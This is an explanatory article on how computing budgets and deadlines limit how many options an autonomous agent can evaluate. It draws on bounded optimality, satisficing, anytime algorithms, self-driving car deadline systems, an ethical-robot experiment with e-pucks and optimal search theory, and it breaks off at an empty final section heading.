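# How limited computing time restricts the options an autonomous agent can consider

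## Why an agent cannot examine every option

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses its own actions without a person approving each one. Examples include warehouse robots, self-driving cars and software that books travel. These agents run on processors of finite speed, and most have to act by a certain time. In that time, an agent can examine only some of the actions open to it, usually a very small fraction. What it does depends largely on which actions it examines and how carefully.

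The agent works in a loop of sensing its situation, generating options, evaluating them, checking them and acting. An option is any action or plan the agent could carry out, and the candidate set is the set of options it generates. Evaluation is the computation that estimates how good or harmful an option would be, and lookahead is how far into the future that computation predicts.

Suppose a person steps out of a doorway in front of a delivery robot in a hospital corridor. The robot can brake, steer left or right at various speeds, or slow down and sound a tone. For each option, it might simulate the next three seconds and estimate the delay and its distance from the person. A safety check then removes options that could lead to physical harm or to a dead end, a position from which the robot can no longer reach its goal. An ethical check might remove a swerve that forces a patient on crutches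 out of the way. The simulations and both checks share one computing budget, the amount of computation available before the robot must act, so the more options the robot considers, the less carefully it can check each one.

### How options multiply

With $b$ actions to choose from at each step and a plan $d$ steps long, there are $b^d$ plans. Ten actions over eight steps give $10^8$, or 100 million, and a ninth step makes it a billion. An agent that enumerates every plan therefore needs a processor ten times as fast to look one step further in the same time, and doubling the speed adds only about 0.3 of a step ($\log_{10} 2$). If the agent is also uncertain which of three outcomes each action will have, the same eight steps contain $30^8$ possible histories, or about 656 billion.

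Chess is the usual example. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon estimated that there are about $10^{24}$ legal continuations over sixteen moves, eight by each player, or roughly 32 legal moves per turn. An exact calculation for the whole game would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe, a comparison by Simon that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

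An agent may not need to evaluate every plan separately, though. A robot on a grid that moves one square north, south, east or west has $4^8 = 65{,}536$ plans of eight steps, but these end on only 81 different squares. If only its position matters, it can evaluate each square once and reuse the result. The saving shrinks when the robot must also track a battery level, the positions of three people and the state of two doors, because each added detail multiplies the number of possible situations, much as each added step multiplies the number of plans.

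### What waiting costs

A huge number of options would do little harm if the world stood still while the agent worked through them. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), wrote down a model that makes the trouble plain. Time runs in steps, and at each step the environment moves to a new state that depends on its present state and on the agent's action:

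$$X(t+1) = f_e(A(t), X(t))$$

An agent's processor executes only a finite number of instructions per step, so a program may well reach the end of a step without a decision. It then outputs a null action or repeats its previous one, while the environment keeps changing. Thinking for another second therefore has consequences, just as braking does. An essay at Edge, a website of short pieces on science, gives the example of someone who could pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car, in which the right decision is of little use if it takes more than a few seconds to reach.

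A deadline is the time after which a decision is useless or an option is no longer available. With a hard deadline, a late answer is worth nothing, or counts as a failure. With a soft deadline, the answer loses value gradually. Russell and Subramanian treat both as facts about the utility function, the measure of how good a history of events is, and not as facts about the environment. In their fixed-deadline case an action is worth the same at any moment up to time $t_d$ and has no effect on utility afterwards. Where time has a steady price $c$, as with a taxi waiting at the kerb, an action of quality $q$ that takes $t$ seconds to find is worth $q - ct$. (They point out that this can only be an approximation, since nobody can go on losing value for ever.)

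Often the agent does not know when the deadline will come. Sometimes it receives a signal when the deadline arrives and can respond immediately with whatever answer it has. Without a signal, it risks missing the deadline if it keeps computing, just as a researcher who keeps revising a paper risks a rival publishing first.

### The best option, and what to ask for instead

In decision theory the ideal is an agent that considers everything it could do and takes the option with the highest expected utility:

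$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_s P_a(s)\,V(s)$$

Here $A$ is the set of all options, $P_a(s)$ is the probability that option $a$ leads to outcome $s$, and $V(s)$ is the value of that outcome. The formula has no term for the effort of computing it. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gave an example of the odd results this can have. To comply fully with the theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize.

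Simon saw no evidence that people carry out such calculations in choices of any complexity. His alternative first separates the options that exist from the subset that the chooser considers. It then simplifies the values, so that an outcome is either satisfactory or not, depending on whether it meets the chooser's aspiration level. The chooser examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets this level, a procedure Simon called satisficing. If satisfactory options are easy to find, the aspiration level rises. If they are not, it falls, or the chooser widens the search to options not considered before. Simon tried something close to this on two middle-game chess positions, looking for a good move instead of the best one, and reduced the $10^{24}$ continuations to fewer than 100 lines of play. This is his own rough estimate from only two positions, but the reduction is so large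 that it is hard to dispute.

Satisficing gives up the guarantee of quality because the outcome depends on the order in which options come up. A house seller with an acceptance price of \$15,000 takes an offer of \$16,000 even if \$25,000 would have come the next day. Simon's answer was that the seller often has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing another, and so cannot compare them. This also seems right for an agent in a changing world, but it leaves open where to set the acceptance level, and therefore when to stop searching. A 1956 sequel shifted the focus from the chooser to the structure of its environment.

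I. J. Good, another statistician, still had the agent maximize but changed what it maximizes. According to Russell and Subramanian, Good in 1971 distinguished ordinary rationality from "type II" rationality, which takes into account the time and effort that deliberation takes. A type II chess program with a time limit for each move would run the sequence of search steps that leads to the best move, out of all the sequences that finish in time. But finding that sequence is itself a computation, often a harder one than choosing the move. Deciding what to compute next, now called metareasoning, is useful in practice only in approximate forms.

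### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian's own proposal is to stop grading actions, or trains of thought, and to grade programs. Take a machine $M$ and the set $\mathcal{L}_M$ of all programs that it can run. Put one of them, $l$, on the machine and let it act in an environment, and the history that results has some utility to the designer. Average that utility over the environments $\mathbf{E}$ that the agent may meet, weighted by how likely each is, to get the program's value $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest value:

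$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

A standard of optimality should apply to an agent's program rather than its individual actions. The best action often takes longer to compute than the situation lasts, so a standard for actions can demand something that no program on the machine can deliver. Designers also control actions only through the programs they write. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold at most $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. Because this number is finite, at least one of them has the best expected score in tournament chess. That program will make bad moves, but it is still optimal if every program that avoids those moves loses more elsewhere.

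A small example shows how the best program depends on the deadline. An agent has three procedures for making the same decision: A takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.2, B takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and C takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7. When time runs out, the agent uses the best answer it has finished. If it has finished none, the result is worth 0.

| Program | Deadline at 6 s | Deadline at 10 s | Deadline anywhere from 0 to 10 s, equally likely |
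|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| B alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C alone | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| A, then B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the deadline is known, the best program is the best procedure that finishes in time. Russell and Subramanian prove this for this class of agents in general. When the deadline is uncertain, C is the wrong choice even though it gives the best answers. Running A before B does only as well as running B alone in this example, but such sequences can do better in other cases.

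Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that must put each letter into a bin before the next one arrives, and compared the best sequence of neural networks with the best single network. At about six letters a minute, the sequence scored roughly 7% higher on the same hardware, and its advantage grew as arrival times became less regular. They assumed the networks' accuracy curve, so the 7% is an illustration rather than a measurement of a real sorter.

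An obvious objection is that nobody knows how to find $l_{\text{opt}}$, the best program for the agent's hardware and environment, for nontrivial problems. The computer scientist Sanmay Das thinks bounded optimality is the right goal for agent design but sees two difficulties. It is unclear which set of expected problems the designer should optimize for, and even for a fixed set, designing a provably optimal agent is typically intractable. Russell and Subramanian concede much of this. Their proofs cover agents that run a fixed sequence of ready-made procedures, and they expect the strict standard to be hard to meet in larger spaces of programs.

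Their reply is a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program $l$ meets it if there is some constant $k$ such that $l$, on a machine $k$ times as fast, does at least as well as any rival $l'$ on the original machine:

$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

This must hold for all environments above some level of complexity $n$, and $V^*$ is the worst result at that level. A program that meets this condition is basically sound and needs only faster hardware. How generous the condition is depends on $k$, the speedup it allows. For an agent that enumerates plans with ten actions per step, a factor of four adds only about 0.6 of a step of lookahead. The factor matters more when the extra speed drains a small robot's battery. The worst-case version also needs no probabilities over environments, which partly addresses Das's worry about expected problems, though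 the designer still has to say which environments count.

### Having an answer when time runs out

An anytime algorithm is a procedure that can stop at any moment and return its best answer so far. A chess program that searches one move ahead, then two, then three, and keeps the best move from the last search it finished, works in this way. Its counterpart is the contract algorithm, which needs to know its total running time in advance and may have nothing to offer if it stops early. (The terms vary: Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, use "anytime" for both and call the kind that can stop at any moment "interruptible".)

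A designer can turn a contract algorithm into an anytime one by running it repeatedly with longer and longer time limits. If the limits are 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds and the interruption comes just before the 8-second run ends, almost 15 seconds have passed and the best finished answer comes from the 4-second run. If the limits keep doubling, the total time elapsed after the first run finishes is always less than four times the limit of the longest finished run, so a processor four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline. Russell and Subramanian use the same doubling to build a single program that is asymptotically bounded-optimal whatever form the time pressure takes, provided it gets a suitable signal for when to stop.

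Even an anytime algorithm needs some time to produce its first answer, and that answer may be poor. The default action is what happens if the agent has chosen nothing when time runs out. It may be harmful. For example, a car whose planner has not finished keeps its current speed and steering angle. A fallback is a simple action or plan, checked in advance, that the agent can switch to when it has found nothing better.

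The mail sorter has both a default and a fallback. By default, the machine jams if it has not dealt with a letter by the time the next one arrives. The fallback is to send the letter to a reject bin, which Russell and Subramanian model as a procedure with a running time of zero, so it is available from the start. The optimal sequence therefore excludes any network whose expected result is worse than rejecting the letter.

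## How a deadline becomes a number of options

Suppose an agent has $T$ seconds before its deadline, its processor performs $S$ operations per second, and evaluating one option takes $C$ operations. The number of options it can examine is

$$n = \frac{S \times T}{C}$$

rounded down. The product $S \times T$ is the computing budget. A hospital robot that has 0.2 seconds to react, a processor that performs a billion operations per second and an evaluation that takes 10 million can examine 20 options. The same sum works in other units, such as seconds of simulated time or, for a language model, tokens of text.

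The cost per option depends on how far ahead the agent looks and in how much detail. If a simulation advances in steps of $\delta$ seconds over a lookahead of $h$ seconds, and each step updates $m$ moving objects at a cost of $c$ operations each, then

$$C = \frac{c\,m\,h}{\delta}$$

Doubling the lookahead halves the number of options, and so does doubling the number of people in the corridor. Real driving software behaves in much the same way. *D3* (Gog, Kalra and colleagues, 2022), a paper on software for self-driving cars, reports that object trackers take longer as the number of cars and pedestrians rises, and that the running time of two trajectory predictors grows linearly with how far ahead they predict. Image size matters too. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* (Weng and Yun, 2026) notes that most of the computation in a convolutional network, the usual kind for processing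 camera images, grows with the area of the image. Shrinking an image to 0.75 of its height and width therefore cuts that computation to about 56%.

### What faster hardware buys

An agent working through a fixed list of options can examine $k$ times as many with a processor $k$ times as fast. Lookahead increases much more slowly with speed. If the agent enumerates every plan, with $b$ actions at each step, the same processor adds only $\log k / \log b$ steps. With three actions per step, a processor ten times as fast lets the agent look about two steps further ahead. With the 32 or so legal moves of a typical chess position, it adds only about two thirds of a move, and adding two moves requires a processor a thousand times as fast.

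So a designer can use a processor that is twice as fast in three very different ways. The agent can consider twice as many options at the present lookahead, consider the same number of options but look twice as far ahead along a single course of action for each, or extend a full tree of plans by a fraction of one decision.

### Where the deadline comes from

In the formula above, $T$ is given. For a physical agent, it usually follows from speed and distance, and a braking car is the easiest case to work out.

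A car is travelling at speed $v$ when an obstacle appears $d$ metres ahead. While its computer works for $t$ seconds the car covers $vt$ metres, and it then needs another $v^2/(2a)$ metres to stop if the brakes slow it at $a$ metres per second squared. It stops short of the obstacle as long as

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

and solving for $t$ gives the longest time it can spend thinking:

$$t_{\max} = \frac{d}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}$$

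With the obstacle 60 m away, a speed of 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking at 6 m/s², this is $3 - 1.67 = 1.33$ seconds. If each option takes 5 milliseconds to evaluate, the car can examine 266 of them. The budget at other speeds looks like this:

| Speed | Longest thinking time | Options at 5 ms each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5.17 s | 1,033 |
| 15 m/s | 2.75 s | 550 |
| 20 m/s | 1.33 s | 266 |
| 25 m/s | 0.32 s | 63 |
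| 30 m/s | −0.5 s | none |

Increasing the speed by 25%, from 20 to 25 m/s, removes three quarters of the options. Even so, the table overstates the number of options at the higher speed. A braking car takes $v/a$ seconds to stop, so a simulation that follows it to a standstill has to cover 3.3 seconds at 20 m/s and 4.2 seconds at 25 m/s. If the computing time per option rises in proportion, the 63 options at 25 m/s become 50.

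At 30 m/s the thinking time is negative. To stop in time, the car would have had to start braking half a second before the obstacle appeared, so no processor could be fast enough. Even if the car brakes immediately, it hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s. This deadline applies only to braking to a stop. Swerving into an empty lane has its own deadline and may still be possible, and braking hard is still worthwhile because it makes the impact less severe.

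The number of options also depends on how hard the car is allowed to brake. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane-keeping systems, defines an imminent collision risk as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid. In the example at 20 m/s, the car reaches that point after one second, when it has examined 200 options. If it goes on to examine the other 66, it will need an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a collision.

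Only part of the 1.33 seconds is available for evaluating options. *Modeling and Scheduling of Fusion Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), like several other works, measures a driving system by its maximum reaction time, which it defines as the longest interval from an outside event to the first response of the brakes or steering. The event can fall between two sensor readings, so a camera that takes ten pictures a second may not capture an obstacle until up to 0.1 seconds after it appears. If the wait for an image, the recognition of the obstacle and the response of the brakes take 0.3 seconds in total, the system has time to evaluate 206 options instead of 266.

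Driving more slowly is often the easiest way to give the car time to consider more options. At 19 m/s instead of 20, it has 0.24 seconds longer and can examine 314 options. Examining that many at 20 m/s would require a processor about 18% faster. However, driving more slowly makes journeys longer even when no obstacle appears.

### A robot that could test thirty actions

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) describe a small robot in enough detail to trace how its simulator's speed and its available computing time limit the options it can consider. They wanted to find out whether a robot could predict how its actions would affect others, and sometimes put itself at risk to keep someone else from harm.

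The robot, called A, was an e-puck, a small wheeled machine common in research. It moved towards a goal in an arena of 220 by 180 cm that contained a "hole" 60 cm square, which existed only in software. A second e-puck, called H, stood in for a human. H could avoid obstacles but had no information about the hole and initially headed straight for it.

Robot A chose its actions using what Winfield and his co-authors call a consequence engine. For each action A might take next, the engine simulated A, H and the arena, and estimated how much danger each robot would end up in. The simulator needed more computing power than A's circuit board had, so it ran on a laptop that communicated with the robot over WiFi. An external tracking system supplied both robots' positions.

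The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, and the engine started afresh every 0.5 seconds. In each cycle it could therefore simulate $600 \times 0.5 = 300$ seconds of events. The designers chose a lookahead of 10 seconds, in which A could move at most 1 m and H about 0.7 m. That left

$$n = \frac{600 \times 0.5}{10} = 30$$

actions per cycle. A lookahead of 5 seconds would have allowed 60 actions, but the engine would have detected the danger to H only when H was half as far from the hole.

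Each of the 30 actions was a move to a particular point. The designers laid a grid of 6 by 5 points over a 1 m by 1 m area around the hole and the goal, with some of the points falling inside the hole. Covering the whole arena at the same spacing would have required roughly 120 points and exceeded the budget, because each cycle would have taken two seconds instead of half a second. The choice of candidates therefore depended partly on the designers knowing in advance where the trouble would be. A robot in an unfamiliar building would have to make that selection itself.

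### Putting the human first

Winfield and colleagues use a simpler case with four actions to explain how the robot weighs its own safety against a person's. A robot and a person are both approaching a hole. They rate danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with a low-speed collision at 4.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls in |
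| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action that leaves the person in the least danger. Here that action is "ahead right", which makes the robot bump into the person and keeps them out of the hole. Because the rule works by comparing the candidate options, leaving out "ahead right" would make the person's danger equal under all of them, and the robot would protect only itself.

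With 30 actions, the robot needed to calculate such scores automatically. The engine gave better scores to grid points closer to A's goal and penalized points that would take A into the hole. When a simulation showed H in danger, a second, stronger score favoured points nearer to H. The engine passed its results to the robot only after testing the complete set of actions, so a half-finished cycle was of no use. In the meantime, A's ordinary controller ran ten times a second, continuing the current action and using infrared sensors to avoid collisions.

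### Three trials

In the first trial, A was alone, and the direct route from its starting point to its goal led into the hole. A went round the hole in every run. In the second trial, H was heading for the hole. A left its route and moved into H's path, which triggered H's obstacle avoidance and made H turn away. A then continued to its goal. This also worked in every run.

The third trial added a second stand-in for a human, H2. H and H2 started at the same distance from the hole, pointed towards it. A saved at least one of them in about 58% of the 33 runs. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gives the counts: 16 runs with one rescue, 3 with two and 14 with none.

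In the 14 failures, Winfield thinks A clearly had time to save one of the robots. Videos of the runs showed A setting off towards one, turning almost at once towards the other, and reaching neither, which Winfield calls dithering. This happened because the two rescues had nearly equal scores, so a small change in any robot's position could reverse their order, and because the engine chose again every half second with no memory of its last choice. Each reversal therefore sent A in a new direction and wasted the distance it had already covered.

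The limit of 30 options did not cause this, because A's candidate set already contained points from which it could intercept either robot. A finer grid would have produced the same tie. Winfield and colleagues attribute the successful runs to small differences in the robots' starting times and positions, which meant that the engine sometimes detected danger to one robot first. Because the engine ran only twice a second, A could be well on its way to that robot before the next cycle. Faster cycles might therefore have made things worse.

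The time budget does matter for two-stage plans such as "turn H away, then go to H2", which the engine never considered because it compared only single destinations. With 30 choices at each stage, there are 900 such plans. Even with only 10 seconds of lookahead for each, simulating them would take 15 seconds, and in one of the published runs it was too late to save either robot after 10.5 seconds. The three double rescues happened because A dealt with the first robot quickly enough to have time for the second.

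A rule that made A stick to its first choice would probably have prevented much of the dithering. The designers left out a rule for choosing between H and H2, partly to test a balanced dilemma and partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide it. That is reasonable for an experiment, but in a working robot, having no rule is also a choice, and here it led to the loss of both "humans" in 14 of 33 runs.

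### Later robots of the same kind

According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a successor to the e-puck system, which ran on small humanoid Nao robots, evaluated only a sample of the possible actions instead of a complete grid. Sampling allows a larger space of actions in the same computing time, but the sample may miss the one good action.

Another approach was to prove properties of the decision rule. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) reports a formal model of the 2014 consequence engine and a proof that the model selects actions that keep humans from harm when it can. But the proof takes the simulator's predictions as given. According to the paper, such a system can perform only as well as its simulator, which in the 2014 experiments had the hole programmed in and assumed that H would keep going in a straight line. Deciding again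 every half second caused the dithering, but it also made up for much of the error from the straight-line assumption, because the prediction improved as A got closer to H.

*Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018) applied a consequence engine to ordinary safety. A robot had to travel down a corridor full of other robots moving at random, and an action counted as unsafe if any of them would come within 22 cm. Its options were a grid of 6 by 3 points, which the engine again worked through about twice a second. Robohub's *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* reports that the mean "danger ratio" fell from about 20% to zero compared with a robot that only reacted to obstacles, with a small increase in travel time and distance. The robot ran 8 to 10 simulations per time step on average, so a useful safety check does not always need many options.

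The 2018 system could also spread its simulations over several computers, which the paper notes can increase the computing budget without limit. This lets the robot consider more options, but only as single actions that each simulation assumes it will keep to. The robot could in principle change its action at every step of a simulation, but the paper rejects searching the resulting full tree of decisions as impractical. With 18 actions, each further decision in the tree would need 18 times as many computers.

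In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (July 2025) wrote that no robots that reason about ethics were in real-world use, and that there would probably be none for some years. He described work on such robots as basic research by a very small community.

### Deadlines that change with the situation

The e-puck's designers chose a fixed period of half a second. On a road, the time available changes constantly, as the table of braking speeds shows, so a fixed period will be too long in some situations and needlessly short in others. The system in *Energy-Efficient Adaptive System Reconfiguration for Dynamic Deadlines in Autonomous Driving* (2021) instead calculates a new deadline from the car's speed each time sensor data arrive. Since reorganizing the software for every possible deadline would be awkward, the system divides the range of deadlines into a few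 modes, each guaranteed to meet the shortest deadline in its part of the range.

D3 ("dynamic deadline-driven"), the system that Gog, Kalra and colleagues published the following year, goes further. Its deadline policy uses information about the surroundings, such as the distance to obstacles, to set a deadline for the whole chain from sensors to steering. It then divides this time among the modules that detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path. Each module uses the most accurate method that will normally finish in its share. The planner is an anytime algorithm and can use all of its time, while the object detector is limited to a handful of ready-made networks and often finishes early.

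If a module still misses its deadline, a handler supplies a quick substitute, such as the previous plan shifted to the car's present position. The next module can also start with incomplete information. After repeated misses, the policy can switch to a backup mode that brakes or pulls over.

A comparison of two object detectors shows why a single setting is not enough, and why driving faster does not always call for a faster detector. The fast detector recognizes a pedestrian at 40 m and the slow, more accurate one at 72 m. At 7 m/s, the car needs 7.66 m to stop with the fast detector and 11.14 m with the slow one, so only the fast one lets it stop in time if someone steps out 10 m ahead. At 17 m/s, the car needs 43.43 m to stop even with the fast detector, which is beyond that detector's 40 m range, so it needs the slow one.

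Gog and colleagues tested D3 in a driving simulator. Two of their scenarios pull in opposite directions. In one, a person steps out from behind a truck and the car has to swerve at once. In the other, the car must stop behind a partly hidden motorcycle in a traffic jam. The figures are the car's speed at the moment of collision, with 0 for no collision:

| Deadline | Person behind truck, driving at 12 m/s | Traffic jam, driving at 10 m/s |
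|---|---|---|
| 125 ms | 5.2 m/s | 9.5 m/s |
| 200 ms | 0 | 7.7 m/s |
| 250 ms | 4.3 m/s | 6.1 m/s |
| 400 ms | 6.6 m/s | 0 |
| 500 ms | 6.9 m/s | 0 |
| D3, changing deadline | 0 | 0 |

No fixed deadline avoids both collisions. The shortest, 125 ms, fails even in the emergency because the detector that fits into it recognizes the person from only 12 m away instead of 20 m. At a driving speed of 13 m/s, every version hit the person behind the truck, including D3, whose impact speed of 8.7 m/s was somewhat higher than that of the version with a fixed 200 ms deadline.

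Over a demanding simulated drive of 50 km, there were 78 collisions when the modules ran at fixed intervals based on their worst-case running times, 36 when each module started as soon as its input arrived, 34 with the best fixed deadline and 25 with changing deadlines. The total reduction was 68%. Enforcing a well-chosen fixed deadline instead of planning for the worst case accounts for 44 of the 53 collisions avoided. Changing the deadline accounts for the other nine, a 26% reduction from the best fixed deadline. That is still a good result for a policy presented as a baseline, especially as only the detector adapted in this test. But the test covered only one simulated route, and nine collisions is a small number to base a comparison on.

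Planning for the worst case does so badly because running times vary widely. In data from a self-driving car by the Chinese company Baidu, the slowest 1% of perception runs took at least 3.3 times as long as the average. If a crowded scene slowed every evaluation in the braking example by that factor, the car could evaluate only 80 options instead of 266. Always limiting it to 80 would leave most of the available computing time unused on an empty road, but if the designer assumed it could always evaluate 266, it would run out of time in a crowd.

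### Recent work on driving deadlines

Weng and Yun's 2026 system varies image resolution instead of swapping networks. They note that D3 has to keep several networks in memory, which is a problem for small computers, so they use a single network that accepts images at two scales. In their simulator tests, lower resolution caused many more traffic-light violations but had little effect on staying in lane, because traffic lights appear smaller in the image than lane markings. They therefore ran the network at 0.75 scale and switched to full scale within 5 m of a traffic light. With a latency limit of 100 ms, this led to 15 red-light violations, compared with 42 at a fixed resolution. The car had the exact locations of the traffic lights, which in practice would require a good map.

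Weng and Yun also measured how the delay between camera and steering affects driving. With delays of up to 100 ms, the car completed at least 92% of its routes. Collisions rose sharply at 150 ms, and at 200 ms the car completed at most 8% of its routes. In these runs the car also made decisions less often as the delay increased, so the drop reflects both older information and fewer corrections. D3's car could stop safely in the traffic jam with a 400 ms deadline, so the delay a car can tolerate seems to depend on its software and the manoeuvre, and each system needs its own measurements.

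Guaranteeing a deadline, as opposed to usually meeting it, is still an open problem. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) points out that every module can finish on time and the whole chain from sensor to brakes can still be too slow. It also considers worst-case running times too pessimistic and averages unsafe, and favours probabilistic bounds. In terms of the budget formula, the designer would choose the largest $n$ for which

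$$P(\text{time to evaluate } n \text{ options} > T) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the rate of missed deadlines that the safety target allows. Some misses will then happen by design. The paper accordingly asks for software that detects a likely miss while the computation is still running, early enough for the car to switch to a safe manoeuvre.

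## How many options are worth examining

The computing budget limits how many options an agent can examine. The agent may do better to examine fewer than the budget allows, because each evaluation takes time and later ones usually improve the choice less than earlier ones. An agent looking for a good option can stop much sooner than one looking for the only safe option.

### Good options and rare ones

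Suppose the values of the available options follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks $n$ options at random, evaluates each without error and takes the best. The middle column below gives the expected value of the option it takes. The last column is for a different problem, in which only 1% of options are acceptable and the agent has to find one.

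| Options examined | Expected value of the best | Chance of finding an acceptable option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 26% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 63% |
| 300 | 2.88 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | over 99.9% |

Going from 10 options to 30 adds 0.50, or 0.025 per extra option. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73, or less than 0.001 per extra option.

If a share $p$ of the options is acceptable, the chance that $n$ random draws include at least one is

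$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$, the agent needs 299 draws to be 95% sure of finding one. For other small values of $p$, it needs about $3/p$ draws.

The braking car in the previous section could examine 266 options in an average scene but only 80 in a crowded one. If the car just needs a good manoeuvre, examining 80 options instead of 266 lowers the quality of the best one it finds by about 0.4 of a standard deviation. If only one manoeuvre in a hundred avoids the pedestrian, the car's chance of finding one falls from 93% to 55%. A test of average driving quality could easily miss this drop, because such situations are rare.

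Both calculations assume that the draws are independent. Thirty slightly different swerves to the left are worth far fewer than 30 independent draws, since whatever blocks one will probably block the others. A regular grid can do better than random draws if the acceptable options lie close together. For example, a grid of target points 20 cm apart cannot miss a circular safe area 30 cm across.

Returns diminish more slowly when a few options are vastly better than the rest, so a long search can be worthwhile. If the share of options worth more than $x$ is $1/x^2$ for every $x$ above 1, the expected value of the best option is about 5.7 with 10 options and 56 with 1,000. Manoeuvres in a corridor are unlikely to vary this much in value, but new drugs or business plans might.

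### Setting an acceptance level

Simon's satisficing agent takes the first option that reaches its aspiration level. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out how high that level should be for an agent that pays a known cost to examine each option. He modeled the options as closed boxes. Opening a box costs $c$ and reveals its value $X$. The agent knows in advance how likely each value is, and it can stop at any time and take the best value found so far.

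Each box has a reservation value $z$, which solves

$$c = E[\max(X - z,\, 0)]$$

The right-hand side is the expected improvement from opening the box if the agent already has an option worth $z$. The agent should open the box if its best option so far is worth less than $z$ and leave it closed if that option is worth more. Weitzman proved that the best policy is to open boxes in descending order of reservation value and stop once the best value found exceeds the reservation value of every closed box.

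If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the equation becomes $c = (1-z)^2/2$. When $c$ is 0.02 per option, $z$ is 0.8. One option in five is better than 0.8, so the agent examines five on average. The option it accepts is worth 0.9 on average, and subtracting 0.10 for the search leaves 0.8.

An agent that fixes the number of options in advance does worse than one that uses an acceptance level, because it can't stop after one option if the first is excellent or continue if the first six are poor. Its best choice is six options, which leaves it with 0.74 on average.

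A processor four times as fast reduces the penalty for examining each option to 0.005, assuming the penalty comes entirely from the time used. The acceptance level rises to 0.9 and the average number of options examined rises to ten. Each option takes a quarter of the time, so the agent examines twice as many in half the time, on average. In this example, the best use of the faster processor improves both the choice and the speed.

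The number of options worth examining also depends on how their values are distributed. Suppose the values still have a mean of 0.5 but follow an exponential distribution, which has no upper limit. With the same deduction of 0.02 for each option examined, the agent should accept the first option worth at least 1.61, and it will examine 25 options on average instead of five. An agent that does not know what the best options are worth therefore cannot be sure when to stop.

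### Which option to examine first

Weitzman's main example involves two technologies that a research department could develop, but his numbers also fit a robot choosing a route. A detour from the usual corridor would save either 55 or 100 seconds, with equal probability, and takes 15 seconds to plan. A shortcut through a storeroom would save 240 seconds if the door is unlocked, but there is an 80% chance that it is locked and the shortcut saves nothing. Checking the shortcut takes 20 seconds.

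The robot gains more on average by starting with the shortcut (78 seconds) than with the detour (75), even though the detour has a higher average saving and a better worst case, and takes less time to examine. Examining only the detour gains 62.5 seconds on average, compared with 28 for only the shortcut. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) gives reservation values of 140 for the option that corresponds to the shortcut and 70 for the one that corresponds to the detour. Starting with the shortcut is better because the robot never has to plan the detour if the door is open. If it plans the detour first, it is still worth checking the door whatever the result.

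(The advantage was smaller in Weitzman's original version, which also charged interest for the longer time that the riskier project took. There the two orders were worth 56.3 and 55.9.)

A deadline can reverse the order. If the robot has time to examine only one route, it should choose the detour. Weitzman pointed out that his rule no longer gives the best order when the agent can open only some of the boxes, and that much the same is true under a binding time limit. The best policy then shifts towards less risky options. This is a serious limitation for agents with hard deadlines, because the rule ranks long shots highly on the basis that the agent will have time to try something else if they fail.

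If the boxes are all alike and the agent can return to an earlier option, a limit on their number does not change the acceptance level. In the uniform example, the agent keeps the level at 0.8 and takes the best option it has when time runs out. If each option disappears unless the agent takes it at once, like gaps in traffic, the agent has to lower the level as the deadline approaches. With three options left, and if examining each one subtracts 0.02 from its payoff, the agent should accept the first if it is worth more than 0.60, the second if it is worth more than 0.48, and the third whatever it is worth. Beyhaghi and Cai report that a simple threshold rule can achieve at least half the expected value of the best policy, even when the agent cannot control the order of the options.

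An agent may also be able to take an option without examining it, which Weitzman's model does not allow. For example, a robot can enter the storeroom without first checking the door. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, finding the best policy is then NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. An agent that decides beforehand which options to examine and which to take unexamined can still guarantee 80% of the best expected value.

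Examining an option can itself be dangerous, as when a robot puts its weight on a plank to find out whether it will hold. In a footnote, Weitzman suggests treating his discount factor as the probability that the examination does not cause a catastrophic accident. With a 1% risk of an accident that ends the search with nothing, the acceptance level in the uniform example falls from 0.80 to 0.76. The fall is small because the only harm from an accident in this model is the lost reward. Including injuries would lower the level further.

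### When more thinking stops being worthwhile

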